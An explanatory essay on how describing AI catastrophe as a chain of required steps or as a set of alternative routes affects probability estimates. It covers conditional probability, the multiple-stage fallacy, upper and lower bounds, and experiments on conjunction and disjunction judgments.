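# Conjunctive and disjunctive framing in probability estimates of AI catastrophe

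## What it means to describe a risk as a chain of steps or as several routes

Estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe for humanity range from almost nothing to near certainty. Making an estimate requires describing the catastrophe, usually in one of two ways. A conjunctive framing describes it as needing several conditions to hold together (A and B and C), while a disjunctive framing describes it as following from any one of several conditions (A or B or C). *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, pairs two well-known examples. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, treated catastrophe as requiring six conditions, while Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in 2022 that any of several conditions would be enough. Both models are simplifications, as the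 entry notes. A real catastrophe might require either two conditions together or a third alone.

Under probability theory, describing the same risk differently should not change its probability. But stated estimates often do change with the description, and people who argue about AI risk now argue about the form of the question too. The arithmetic comes first because it determines what a consistent person should answer.

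### The arithmetic of "and" and "or"

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives the usual definition: P(B given A) equals P(A and B) divided by P(A). A fair die lands on 1 with probability 1/6, but given that it lands on an odd number, the probability of a 1 is 1/3. Rearranging the definition and applying it twice gives the chain rule:

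P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The conditions in such a chain are called stages, and each probability after the first is conditional on the earlier stages having occurred. Suppose A and B each have a probability of 50% and always occur together. Then P(B given A) is 100% and the chance of both is 50%. Multiplying the two unconditional probabilities gives 25%, half the correct figure. Multiplying along the chain produces a stage-by-stage estimate, as opposed to a direct estimate, which is a single number for the whole outcome.

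For "or", the rule is P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B). The subtraction removes what the addition counted twice. The chance that a die lands odd is 1/2 and the chance that it lands below 4 is 1/2, but 1 and 3 are on both lists, so the chance of "odd or below 4" is 4/6. With more than two routes it is simpler to work out the chance that none of them happens and take that from 1:

P(at least one of A, B, C) = 1 − P(not A) × P(not B given not A) × P(not C given neither A nor B)

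The probability that at least one of several routes leads to disaster depends on how much the routes overlap. If five routes each have a probability of 10%, the total is 50% if no two can happen together, 41% if they are independent, and 10% if they are really one event under five names. The structure alone implies only that a conjunction is never more probable than its least probable condition, and that a disjunction is never less probable than its most probable one.

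Ana will be stuck on her doorstep after work if three things all happen: she has left her keys at the office, her flatmate is out, and the neighbour who keeps a spare key does not answer the bell. She puts 20% on having left the keys, 50% on the flatmate being out if she has, and 40% on the neighbour not answering if both of those have happened. Her chance of being stuck is 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.40, or 4%.

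Ana can also add up the ways she might get in. There is an 80% chance that she has her keys. If she doesn't, her flatmate may be home, which adds 20% × 50%, or 10%. If the flatmate is out too, the neighbour may let her in, which adds 20% × 50% × 60%, or 6%. The total is 96%, which leaves a 4% chance that she is locked out. This must match her earlier answer because both calculations use the same beliefs.

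By one of De Morgan's laws, "not (A and B)" means the same as "not A or not B". Every conjunctive account of catastrophe is therefore also a disjunctive account of survival. Conversely, if any one of several failures would be fatal, survival means avoiding them all. The term "conjunctive" is therefore clear only when it is specified whether it describes catastrophe or survival. *A model based approach to AI existential risk*, for instance, contrasts pessimistic views on which survival is conjunctive with optimistic views on which survival is disjunctive.

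Ana's chain also leaves out the possibility that her lock jams, in which case neither her own keys nor anyone else's will help. If she puts 1% on that, independently of the rest, her chance of being stuck outside rises from 4% to just under 5%. The outcome is now a disjunction of two routes, one of which is itself a chain. The 4% was correct for that chain alone. A chain gives the probability of the whole outcome only if the outcome can't happen any other way.

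*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, turns a two-step argument for doom (AI will become extremely powerful; if it does, it will destroy humanity) into four ways of surviving. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming that powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If powerful systems do arrive, their goals might lead them to leave humans alone, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Humanity perishes only if all four fail. The paper compares this to tossing up to four coins, where a single head is enough to survive. If each way of surviving has a 50% chance, given that the ones before it have failed, the probability of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. That probability is about 66% if each chance is 10%, and 0.01% if each is 90%.

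Those last two results differ by a factor of 6,561. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly apply that factor to the chance of survival instead of the chance of destruction. The optimist's chance of survival is 99.99% and the pessimist's is about 34%, a ratio of a little under three. The mistake is small, but it suggests how easily readers of the same table could get very different impressions of how far apart the two sides are, depending on which chance they compare.

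Cappelen and colleagues use survival stories because they think a story of destruction invites people to call it speculative, while a list of survival stories puts the burden of proof on the sceptic, who has to explain how humanity gets through. This is a reason to change the form for its effect on readers, and it doesn't affect the equivalence, which holds as long as the two lists match. It is reasonable to worry that they don't. Cappelen and colleagues allow that one could add a fifth entry for other survival stories, and Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, a commentary on their paper, includes uncertainty about the space of possible states among the factors that affect any such estimate.

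A risk can be conjunctive at one scale and disjunctive at another. *AI doom is not only disjunctive* proposes treating the risk from any single project to build human-level AI as conjunctive and fairly unlikely, and the risk from all such projects over time as disjunctive and more likely. To use invented numbers, if fifty projects each carried a 2% risk and those risks were independent (a generous assumption), the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 64%.

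### What a probability means for something that can happen once

Ana could keep a diary and count how often she forgets her keys, but nobody can count how often civilization ends. If probabilities are simply frequencies, a one-off event like this has no probability. Richard von Mises, who defined probability as the limit of a frequency in an endless series of trials, accepted this consequence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that the "probability of death" of a single person "has no meaning at all for us". By that standard, the probability of an AI catastrophe has no meaning either.

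People who give such probabilities nearly always mean a degree of belief. The traditional way to make this precise is a bet. Someone whose degree of belief in an event is 10% regards 10p as the fair price to buy or sell a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens. A bet on human extinction looks absurd, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom remarked in *Existential risks* (2002) that only a fool would place one, since no winner could collect. The usual solution is to ask what price a person regards as fair, whether or not any money changes hands.

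Betting prices also show what is wrong with inconsistent beliefs. Let A and B be two routes to a disaster that cannot both happen. Someone prices a ticket that pays £1 if A or B happens at 10p, but prices separate £1 tickets on A and B at 8p and 7p. An opponent buys the combined ticket from this person for 10p and sells them the other two for 15p. The person loses 5p whatever happens, because the payouts cancel if A or B happens and no ticket pays out if neither does. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and call a person's probabilities coherent if no one can construct a Dutch book against them. Frank Ramsey, who saw the connection in the 1920s, thought it absurd that an incoherent person would choose differently when someone merely presented the same options in another form.

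A framing effect is a change in a person's answer caused by the wording or layout of a question whose content is unchanged. In the standard demonstration, reported in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the results were described as lives saved, 72% chose the programme that would save 200 people for certain over one with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Another 155 people read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths, and only 22% chose the certain option, in which 400 people would die.

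A less famous pair of problems in the same paper bears more directly on chains. One group imagined a two-stage game with a 75% chance of ending at the first stage with nothing and a 25% chance of reaching the second, where the player would get either $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $45. They had to choose between these options before the game began, and 74% chose the $30. Another group chose between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. These are the same two gambles once the probabilities of the stages are multiplied, yet only 42% of this group chose the $30. One participant in ten played for real money. Splitting the gamble into stages changed people's choices, but Tversky and Kahneman didn't measure stated probabilities, so the result leaves open whether anyone's estimate changed.

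A coherent estimate can still be inaccurate, since a person can be coherent at 0.001% or at 99%. Ramsey also tested a habit of belief by how well it matches the facts. For someone who judges toadstools by their colour, the best degree of belief that a yellow one is unwholesome is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. There is no comparable set of AI catastrophes to count, so readers have to judge an estimate's accuracy indirectly, mostly by how well the same people or methods have done on questions that now have answers.

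### Which catastrophe, by when, and on what condition

Two estimates can also differ because they are estimates of different things, which is not a framing effect. The first thing to check is how the event is defined. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have achieved. Bostrom's later paper *Existential Risk* refers to "premature extinction" and applies the idea to any intelligent life that began on Earth, not just humans. Greaves explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that "premature" matters because humanity will die out eventually, if only through the heat death of the universe, and an extinction as late as physics permits would not be a catastrophe in any sense relevant to decisions.

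Authors define catastrophe differently. Cappelen and colleagues include extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of the ability to make meaningful choices, but exclude a world in which AI systems only hold political control. They add that a stricter notion of doom has a lower probability. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the meaning of the popular shorthand "P(doom)" varies from one person to the next, and there is no standard method for calculating it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists typical figures of 0% for the computer scientist Yann LeCun, about 50% for Geoffrey Hinton and almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, with no common date or condition attached. A more specific question helps somewhat. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put one survey question to 241 language models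 and got a median of 10%, but the question was about "extinction or similar disempowerment", so the figure cannot be used for extinction alone.

An estimate also depends on the period it covers. Someone who thinks there is a steady 0.5% chance of catastrophe each year should give about 5% for the next ten years and about 22% for the next fifty. Assumptions matter too. In 2021, Carlsmith estimated the risk at about 5% by 2070, which included a 35% chance that the relevant kind of AI would not be feasible by then. Assuming that it is feasible, the estimate rises to about 8% (5% divided by the remaining 65%). Carlsmith warned that the numbers were specific to 2070 and would be higher for a later date or if sufficiently advanced systems were assumed.

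Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the chance of destruction is significant, "say at least 5%". The similarity to Carlsmith's estimate doesn't show that they agree, because their estimate covers a few thousand years and his covered half a century. They also include misuse of AI by a terrorist group, while Carlsmith counted only systems that seek power against their makers' intentions.

Suppose, though, that two questions name the same event, date and condition, and differ only in that one describes a chain of steps and the other a set of routes. A coherent person would give both the same probability. Do real people's answers depend on the form? If so, which form lowers the estimate and which raises it? And when the two estimates differ, is either reliably closer to the truth?

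## How multiplying stages can make an estimate too low, and listing routes too high

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for US president. He split the race into six stages, from the crowded early months through the Iowa and New Hampshire votes to a possible convention fight, and gave Trump about a 50% chance of surviving each. Multiplying the six chances gives 1/64, or about 1.6%. In May 2016 Trump won the Indiana primary and became the presumptive nominee. On the Media's *FiveThirtyEight vs. the Data Detractors* (2016) covered the hand-wringing that followed.

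One upset can't show that 2% was too low, since about one event in fifty with that probability should happen. The numbers for the separate stages are easier to criticise. By March 2016 Trump had got through four stages, and Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of getting through the other two. Prediction markets put his chance at 74%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), pointed out the gap on Facebook. He called the error behind it the multiple-stage fallacy, which means listing stages on the way to an outcome, giving each too low a probability, and multiplying. He blamed three habits. People don't raise the later probabilities enough after assuming that the earlier stages happened. They overlook other ways of reaching the outcome. They also prefer middling probabilities, so every extra stage lowers the product.

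"We made a big mistake," Silver wrote in a post-mortem quoted in Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, adding that his early forecasts had not come from a statistical model. He seems to have decided that he should have started from 10–12%, a figure Wang (2016) discussed at a reader's request in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*. Trump would still have been a long shot at those odds, and Yudkowsky agreed that a low starting number might have been reasonable. The disagreement is therefore over a factor of five or six in the starting estimate, and over how far Silver's numbers should have moved as Trump kept winning.

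### Early stages as evidence about later ones

Suppose a candidate is either strong (20%) or weak (80%). A strong candidate gets through each of six stages with a probability of 95%, and a weak one with a probability of 40%. Before the race, the chance of getting through any particular stage is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 51%, which is close to Silver's figure. Multiplying 51% by itself six times gives 1.8%. But the stages have a common cause, the candidate's strength, and the true chance of getting through all six is

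0.2 × 0.95⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶ = 15%

This is more than eight times as high. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the candidate is strong, because a weak candidate almost never gets through six stages in a row.

| Stage | Chance of passing, judged before the race | Chance of passing, given that the candidate passed every earlier stage | Chance of passing this stage and all earlier ones |
|---|---|---|---|
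| 1 | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| 2 | 51% | 60% | 31% |
| 3 | 51% | 72% | 22% |
| 4 | 51% | 82% | 18% |
| 5 | 51% | 89% | 16% |
| 6 | 51% | 92% | 15% |

Each success makes it more likely that the candidate is strong. After four successes that probability has risen from 20% to 89%, and the chance of getting through the last two stages is 82%. The market's 74% for Trump looks unremarkable beside that. (The dependence can also run the other way. If early wins made rivals unite against the front-runner, later stages would get harder, and multiplying the unconditional numbers would give too high a total.)

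Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* describes the same mistake in the murder trial of Sally Clark, a British mother whose two baby sons died suddenly just over a year apart. An expert witness squared the chance of one such death, about 1 in 8,500, and got 1 in 73 million for two. Squaring is right only if a first death has no bearing on the risk of a second, but brothers share genes and a home, which can affect the risk for both.

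People who know the rule can still adjust too little. Yudkowsky thinks people who imagine Trump winning four stages change their minds much less than people who watch him do it. In the example above, someone who raised each later probability only half as far as necessary would get about 6%, less than half the correct figure, and could still honestly say that every number was conditional.

Yudkowsky also criticized a blog post by Jeff Kaufman on cryonics, the practice of freezing people at death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Kaufman had listed the many things that could go wrong and estimated a low chance of success. Yudkowsky called the post an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replied that he had already stated in a footnote that each probability assumed none of the earlier failures had happened.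 For instance, he had given a low probability to simulated people being too expensive to run, because a world that got that far would probably have very cheap computers. He conceded that it is "really hard" to imagine several surprising successes and take in what they would mean, and called this a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Yudkowsky's post also appeared, showed how hard it could be to condition each estimate on the earlier stages succeeding. Kaufman's numbers implied roughly a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would all go well. If they did, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry. An industry like that would also fund research into revival, making most of the later failures less likely. To account for this, Kaufman would have had to think of such explanations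 and then adjust about thirty numbers for them.

*Multiple stages of fallacy* (AronT, 2023) considers this the main problem with stage-by-stage estimates. General hunches, such as that incentives are powerful or that change comes in jumps, influence a person's answers at several stages, and people don't automatically revise a hunch when they suppose that one stage went unexpectedly. AronT adds that people usually make these calculations because someone disagrees with them. Every stage that goes the other person's way is then evidence for that person's whole view, including the parts they couldn't explain. A trader who loses money on Microsoft, Walmart and Pfizer on three successive days should hesitate before betting against the market on Boeing, even if the reasons for each trade were unrelated. AronT also sketches a proof that an idealised reasoner, after assuming that enough outputs of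 a simple process were correct, comes to trust the next one. That result holds in the limit of a long sequence, so it doesn't show how much to revise an estimate after three stages.

One remedy is to make the common cause explicit. In an exchange with Soares, Carlsmith suggests asking how likely it is that Trump is a very effective campaigner, and allowing separately for the chance that he wins without being one. The calculation for the strong and weak candidates does this. The remedy works when the forecaster can name the cause, which is much easier after the event.

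The same issue came up more recently with an estimate by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog. Reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he put the chance of extinction from misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human interests) at 2.6%. He multiplied the probabilities of five steps: developers build superintelligent agents (90%), ordinary training fails to align them (30%), better methods fail too (30%), humanity doesn't respond to near misses by shutting the systems down (40%), and the systems are able to defeat everyone (80%). He denied committing the multiple-stage fallacy, because he was "explicitly conditioning on the failure of the other stages". Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that saying the estimates are conditional isn't enough. He criticised Bentham's Bulldog for taking an "outside view" of each step, which means judging it by general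 uncertainty instead of by what the world would be like if the earlier steps had happened.

The 30% for better methods is the number most open to this criticism. If ordinary training has failed, the problem is harder than Bentham's Bulldog expected, which is a reason to expect trouble with better methods too. Raising that number to 60% would double the total to 5.2%. He may already have allowed for this, but we can't tell from the figure alone. The same difficulty arises in accusing anyone of this mistake.

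### Routes around a stage

Silver's sixth stage, a fight at the convention, turned out to be optional because Trump collected enough delegates beforehand. Yudkowsky didn't think this mattered much to the forecast, but he had seen other estimates go wrong by treating optional stages as required. The full probability of a catastrophe is

P(catastrophe) = P(all stages and catastrophe) + P(not all stages) × P(catastrophe given not all stages)

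If the stages together guarantee a catastrophe, the first term is the product of the stage probabilities. Leaving out the second term is safe only if that term is close to zero. Similarly, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that blocking an essential step reduces the risk from one pathway, but that a claim about overall risk also requires looking at the alternatives.

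Bentham's Bulldog's estimate shows how much the second term can matter. His chain gives 2.6% for misaligned AI only, and he separately gave 8% to people misusing AI. If the two are independent, the total is a little over 10%, about four times the 2.6%. He said what the 2.6% covered, but a reader who quoted it as his estimate of AI catastrophe would be wrong. Harms thinks the list also omits other dangers, including a gradual loss of human influence with no decisive takeover and dangers nobody has thought of yet.

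Dangers nobody has thought of are hard to quantify, but leaving them out of an estimate in effect gives them a probability of zero. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) addresses a similar gap in reports on very small risks. If a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, that figure assumes the report's argument is sound. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is. Multiplying the two gives one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk. The correction is this large because the reported risk is so small. It would change an estimate of 5% much less, and the same reasoning would normally lower an estimate of 95%.

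Omitting routes doesn't always make an estimate much too low. Kaufman considered other ways to be revived after cryonic freezing and thought them negligible. He gave physical revival, as opposed to scanning and simulating the brain, less than a 0.1% chance because the chemicals that protect tissue during freezing are so toxic. AronT suspects that critics generally overstate the effect of omitted routes, because an outcome often more or less implies the stages listed for it. Winning an election, for example, requires entering it. For stages like these, the second term is close to zero.

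People sometimes disagree about whether a stage belongs in the chain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, include the availability of robot bodies, which they put at 60%, among the requirements for AI that transforms the economy. They tell readers who think robots are unnecessary to enter 100% instead, which removes the stage. They also take some care to condition later estimates on earlier stages. Their estimate of about 50% that factories could make enough chips assumes that hardware has already become a hundred times cheaper and more energy-efficient for the same work, because an earlier stage requires it.

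### The pull towards middling numbers

Multiplying stages can give too low an estimate even if the estimator has thought of every route. Soares points out in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n stages will end up near 1/2ⁿ, whatever the stages are about. That is 1/8 (12.5%) for three stages and 1/64 (about 1.6%) for six. He raised this because Carlsmith's 5% estimate fell between the two.

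The total shouldn't depend on how finely someone divides the path. If a 50% stage is split into two equal steps, each should get about 71%, so a person who gives each step 50% has lowered their estimate for the stage to 25% without noticing. An overall estimate of 50% requires an average of 89% per stage over six stages and 93% over ten. Such numbers can sound arrogant. Yudkowsky noted that the market's 74% for Trump winning the nomination required something like a 90% chance of winning enough delegates and then an 80% chance of winning the convention. He thought people who had read the research on overconfidence would be especially reluctant to write down such high numbers.

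*generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives a more extreme example. In a fictional dialogue, a pessimist argues that two dozen things will change once AI becomes stronger than humans, and that nobody can get them all right on the first attempt. An optimist asks whether this is the multiple-stage fallacy. If a statement with a true probability of 90% is divided into 24 parts, giving each part a confident-sounding 95% produces only 29%. Each part would need about 99.6% for the product to reach 90%. The parts in this argument are conditions for survival, so the low product makes catastrophe look likely.

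The replies disagree about what the mistake is. One commenter jokingly uses the term "multiple stage fallacy fallacy" for the belief that the chain rule, which is a theorem, is false. This commenter thinks the errors are treating optional stages as required and failing to condition each stage's probability on the earlier stages. Another puts more weight on people's reluctance to give high probabilities. Someone who won't go above 80% on any of ten steps can't get a total above 11%.

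Which of these errors matters more depends on the chain. With the strong and weak candidates, someone who conditioned perfectly but refused to go above 80% on any step would get 11% instead of 15%. Someone who ignored conditioning would get 1.8%, a much larger error. In a chain of 24 nearly certain steps, refusing to go above 80% would be enough by itself to reduce the estimate to about 0.5% (0.8²⁴).

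Yudkowsky said he had never used this style of reasoning and advised others not to, which is a stronger conclusion than any of this supports. Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the word "fallacy" doesn't distinguish between breaking a question into stages and making one of the three mistakes while doing so. A critic can then apply the label to a chain of stages without finding an error in it. Another commenter saw little evidence that the error was common and worried more about overconfidence in flimsy models. That worry is compatible with concern about the fallacy, because giving each stage too low a probability produces too much confidence that the outcome won't happen.

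Kaufman defended the method on practical grounds. Businesses routinely estimate what share of website visitors will buy something by multiplying the share who get through each step, and he says this works much better than guessing the final share. The comparison is partly fair, but a business can get conditional rates by counting how many of the people who reached each step continued, and nobody has such counts for civilizations.

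A commenter on Kaufman's Facebook page offered more relevant evidence. The commenter had made predictions for the Good Judgment Project, which ran large forecasting tournaments, and recalled that the top forecasters broke questions into stages "all the time". This is one person's recollection, and most questions in such tournaments resolve within about a year. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that breaking questions into stages is hopeless.

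One person replying to AronT, possibly as a joke, gave a good forecaster a 90% chance of not underestimating the first stage, 80% for the second, and so on down to 50% for the sixth. Multiplying these gives an 8% chance of not underestimating any stage, so the person concluded that the six-stage total is almost certainly too low. But this reasoning also multiplies six middling probabilities to get a small one, which is the method it criticizes. It also leaves out the possibility that an overestimate at one stage could offset an underestimate at another.

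### The same mistakes in a list of routes

People's tendency to choose probabilities near the middle lowers a product only if the true probabilities are higher than the ones they choose. Suppose three stages each have a true probability of 5% and a cautious person gives each of them 20%. The product rises from 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 125. Bentham's Bulldog similarly argued in his own defence that people also forget to multiply the probabilities an argument depends on, so "errors are possible in both directions".

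Lists of routes are especially easy to overrate, because each particular route to a disaster is usually unlikely. Soares reverses his earlier arithmetic by assigning each of n routes a 50% chance, given that none of the earlier ones has happened. The chance of avoiding them all is then 1/2ⁿ, and the chance of at least one is (2ⁿ − 1)/2ⁿ. Three routes give 7/8, and six give 63/64, or about 98%. A person with no real information could therefore reach 2% or 98% just by choosing whether to join six statements with "and" or "or".

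Overlap adds a further error. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the world's defences are weak. If they are, five routes to disaster each have an independent 20% chance of succeeding, and if they aren't, none can succeed. Each route then has a 4% chance overall. The correct total is

0.2 × (1 − 0.8⁵) = 13%

Adding the five figures of 4% as if at most one route could succeed gives 20%. If a nervous forecaster also rates each route at 10% instead of 4%, the sum is 50%, nearly four times the correct answer. Most of the excess in this example comes from overrating the routes, and the rest from ignoring the overlap. Ignoring a common cause therefore makes "all of these" look too unlikely and "at least one of these" look too likely.

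Adding the routes' probabilities produces an obvious error once the total passes 100%, as when eleven routes at 10% each add up to 110%. Treating the same routes as independent gives 69%, which looks plausible even if they are all versions of one scenario. The error is harder still to catch if a writer says only that the case for catastrophe is disjunctive and never puts a number on the routes.

Kaufman noticed the problem in his own cryonics estimate. Several stages all had to succeed, but he had written the estimate as a list of ways to fail, and the first version had several entries for "other". Together they gave a 75% chance of failure for reasons he couldn't name. After talking to people, he decided that the list of named failures was nearly complete and cut most of the "other" entries. Overestimating the chances of failure is the same mistake as underestimating the chances of success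 at each stage, so a critic could describe his first version as either a multiple-stage fallacy or its reverse.

The list can also consist of dates. Harms imagines someone estimating survival year by year over a century of superintelligent AI. Knowing little about any particular year, such as 2093, this person gives each one a 99% chance of survival because that sounds reasonable. The chance of surviving all hundred years is then 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of doom. Harms, who is himself very pessimistic about AI, offers this as an example of bad reasoning, because someone who had already survived ninety years alongside such systems would have learned a great deal about whether they were dangerous.

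### Lower and upper bounds

A chain that omits some routes can still be useful as a bound. If several conditions together are enough to cause a catastrophe, then every case in which they all hold is a case of catastrophe, and so

P(catastrophe) ≥ P(all the conditions hold)

The product of the stages is therefore a lower bound. The same reasoning applies to survival. If another set of conditions is together enough for survival, their product is a lower bound on survival, and subtracting it from 1 gives an upper bound on catastrophe:

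P(catastrophe) ≤ 1 − P(all the survival conditions hold)

Ana, who might get stuck on her doorstep, can calculate both a lower and an upper bound on that risk. Her original three-stage chain gives a lower bound of 4%. She can get in if she has her keys and the lock works. The chances of these are 80% and 99%, so she has at least a 79.2% chance of getting in and at most a 20.8% chance of being stuck. The true figure, just under 5%, is much closer to the lower bound because her flatmate and neighbour make her less dependent on her keys.

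Multiplying the probabilities of a list of conditions can give an upper or a lower bound, depending on whether the conditions are necessary or sufficient. If a catastrophe requires every condition but could still fail to happen when they all hold, the product is an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe. Soares instead lists conditions for survival, suggesting that for humanity to survive to 2070 "we need all three": at least twenty years to prepare, an alignment problem that turns out fairly easy, and a research culture that takes the problem seriously and competently. With illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the product is 22.5%. If humanity does need all three, the probability of survival is at most that, and the probability of catastrophe is at least 77.5%.

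Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without all three conditions. For example, a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem, or people might manage with less than twenty years. If he is right, and if the three conditions together would be enough for survival, then the probability of survival is at least 22.5% and the probability of catastrophe is at most 77.5%. The same probabilities that seemed to support near-certain catastrophe now rule out only the most pessimistic estimates.

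Someone who accepted both that version of the survival list and Carlsmith's original 5% as a lower bound could conclude only that the risk is between 5% and 77.5%. The range is wide because it includes every future in which neither the full catastrophe chain nor the full survival chain comes true. To narrow it, they would have to estimate how likely catastrophe is in those futures.

Bounds of this kind are robust to the multiple-stage fallacy. If a person underrates the stages of a catastrophe, the product is too low, but it is still a lower bound. Underrating the stages of survival likewise raises the upper bound, which remains valid. Overrating stages is more dangerous because it can put the real probability outside the range. Sometimes this mistake is detectable because the bounds contradict each other. If a person gives two catastrophe stages 80% each, their lower bound is 64%. If they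 also give two survival stages 70% each, their upper bound is 51%, so at least one of the four estimates must be too high.

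## What experiments show about judging compound events

Since the 1970s, psychologists have mostly found that people who judge a conjunction as a whole usually rate it too high, and that people who judge a disjunction as a whole often rate it too low. This doesn't refute the idea behind the multiple-stage fallacy, that multiplying stages tends to produce numbers that are too low. Most people in the experiments were not doing what Silver did when he multiplied six chances.

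### Bets on marbles and buttons

Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between gambles. In one set, a player could win by drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red, by drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, or by drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red. The player put the marble back after each draw. The chance of seven reds in a row is 0.9⁷, or 48%, and the chance of at least one red is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%. Most people preferred seven in a row to the single draw, and the single draw to "at least one", although the bet they preferred was less likely to win in both cases.

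The usual explanation is anchoring, which means that people stay too close to the probability of a single draw. Someone who starts from 90% doesn't come down far enough for seven draws, and someone who starts from 10% doesn't go up far enough. The bets show the direction of the error but not its size, since a person could make both choices after misjudging each chance by only a few percentage points.

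In *Illusory causal connections and their effect on subjective probability*, Yousif and Keil (2020) measured how much people underestimate the probability of disjunctions. They asked 300 people online to imagine a jar with 19 blue marbles and one red one. A player would draw twenty times, replacing the marble each time, and win by drawing the red one at least once, which has a probability of 64%. People could choose this game or a single draw from another jar, with a 60%, 65% or 70% chance of winning depending on the group. About 72% chose the single draw, and the share hardly changed with the odds. When Yousif and Keil asked other groups to estimate the chance of winning with twenty draws, the average answer was 42%.

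They then presented the same odds in a different story, in which each press of a button has a 1-in-100 chance of yielding a prize and the player may press it 100 times. The chance of at least one prize is 63%, yet 71 people out of 100 preferred the button to a single 65% chance, and about half preferred it even when the single chance was 70% or 75%. People who estimated the button's chances numerically were roughly right on average. Other groups had to divide 100% among no prize, one prize and several prizes. They assigned "no prize" 62% for marbles and 25% for buttons, although the correct answer is about 36% for both.

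So people don't always underestimate disjunctions. Yousif and Keil think that people imagine the button drawing from a stock of prizes that must produce one by about the hundredth press, while replacing the marble reminds them that earlier draws don't affect later ones, though they allow that there could be other explanations. Anchoring alone can't explain the difference, because the probability of success on each try was equally low in both stories.

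The button has the same odds as Harms's imagined century of superintelligent AI, in which a 1% risk each year adds up to a 63% chance of doom. Whether readers find 63% surprisingly high may depend on whether they think of the years as separate draws or as presses of a button that is bound to work eventually.

### How a detail can raise an estimate

A conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts, but people often judge that it is. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) named this the conjunction fallacy. Their best-known problem describes Linda, a bright and outspoken woman of 31 who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. When they asked 142 undergraduates whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, 85% chose the second. The description makes Linda sound like a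 feminist and nothing like a bank teller, and people seem to have chosen the option that resembled her more.

The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman therefore asked another 119 people to rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale, where that reading makes less sense, and 82% still rated the conjunction higher. The share fell to 56% when people chose which statement to bet on for a hypothetical $10, and to 36% among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses. When the researchers removed the character sketch and called Linda only "a 31-year-old woman", almost everyone answered correctly.

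Even experts judged a combination of events more likely than one of its parts. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 doctors to rank, by likelihood, the symptoms that a patient with a blood clot in the lung might have. Shortness of breath is typical in such cases, and partial paralysis is very unusual. In five problems of this kind, an average of 91% of the doctors ranked a combination of a typical and an unusual symptom above the unusual symptom alone. Of the 62 doctors asked afterwards, 60 said they had understood that a patient with one listed symptom could also have others.

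The experiment closest to forecasting AI risk took place at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average was 0.14%. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two powers would suspend relations. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high, although the combined event has to be less likely. Both averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few large answers. Students made the same error when one group gave a 2.2% probability to a flood in North America that would drown more than a thousand people, and another gave 3.1% to an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood.

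In both cases the added event supplied a cause. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people naturally ask how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred, and that this higher number then raises their estimate for the two together. A scenario in which each development leads plausibly to the next can therefore make an outcome seem more likely than simply mentioning it would. A conjunctive description of AI catastrophe could thus raise estimates, whereas critics of stage-by-stage estimates worry that it lowers them. The effect probably depends on whether people read the steps as a story or estimate a probability for each.

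Small changes to a question can make the error much rarer. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five percent gave a higher figure for the combination. When students first had to estimate the percentage of men over 55, 31% made the error. Asking how many men out of 100 fitted each description lowered the error rate to 25%, and doing both lowered it to 11%. Thinking about the parts helped people notice that one group included the other.

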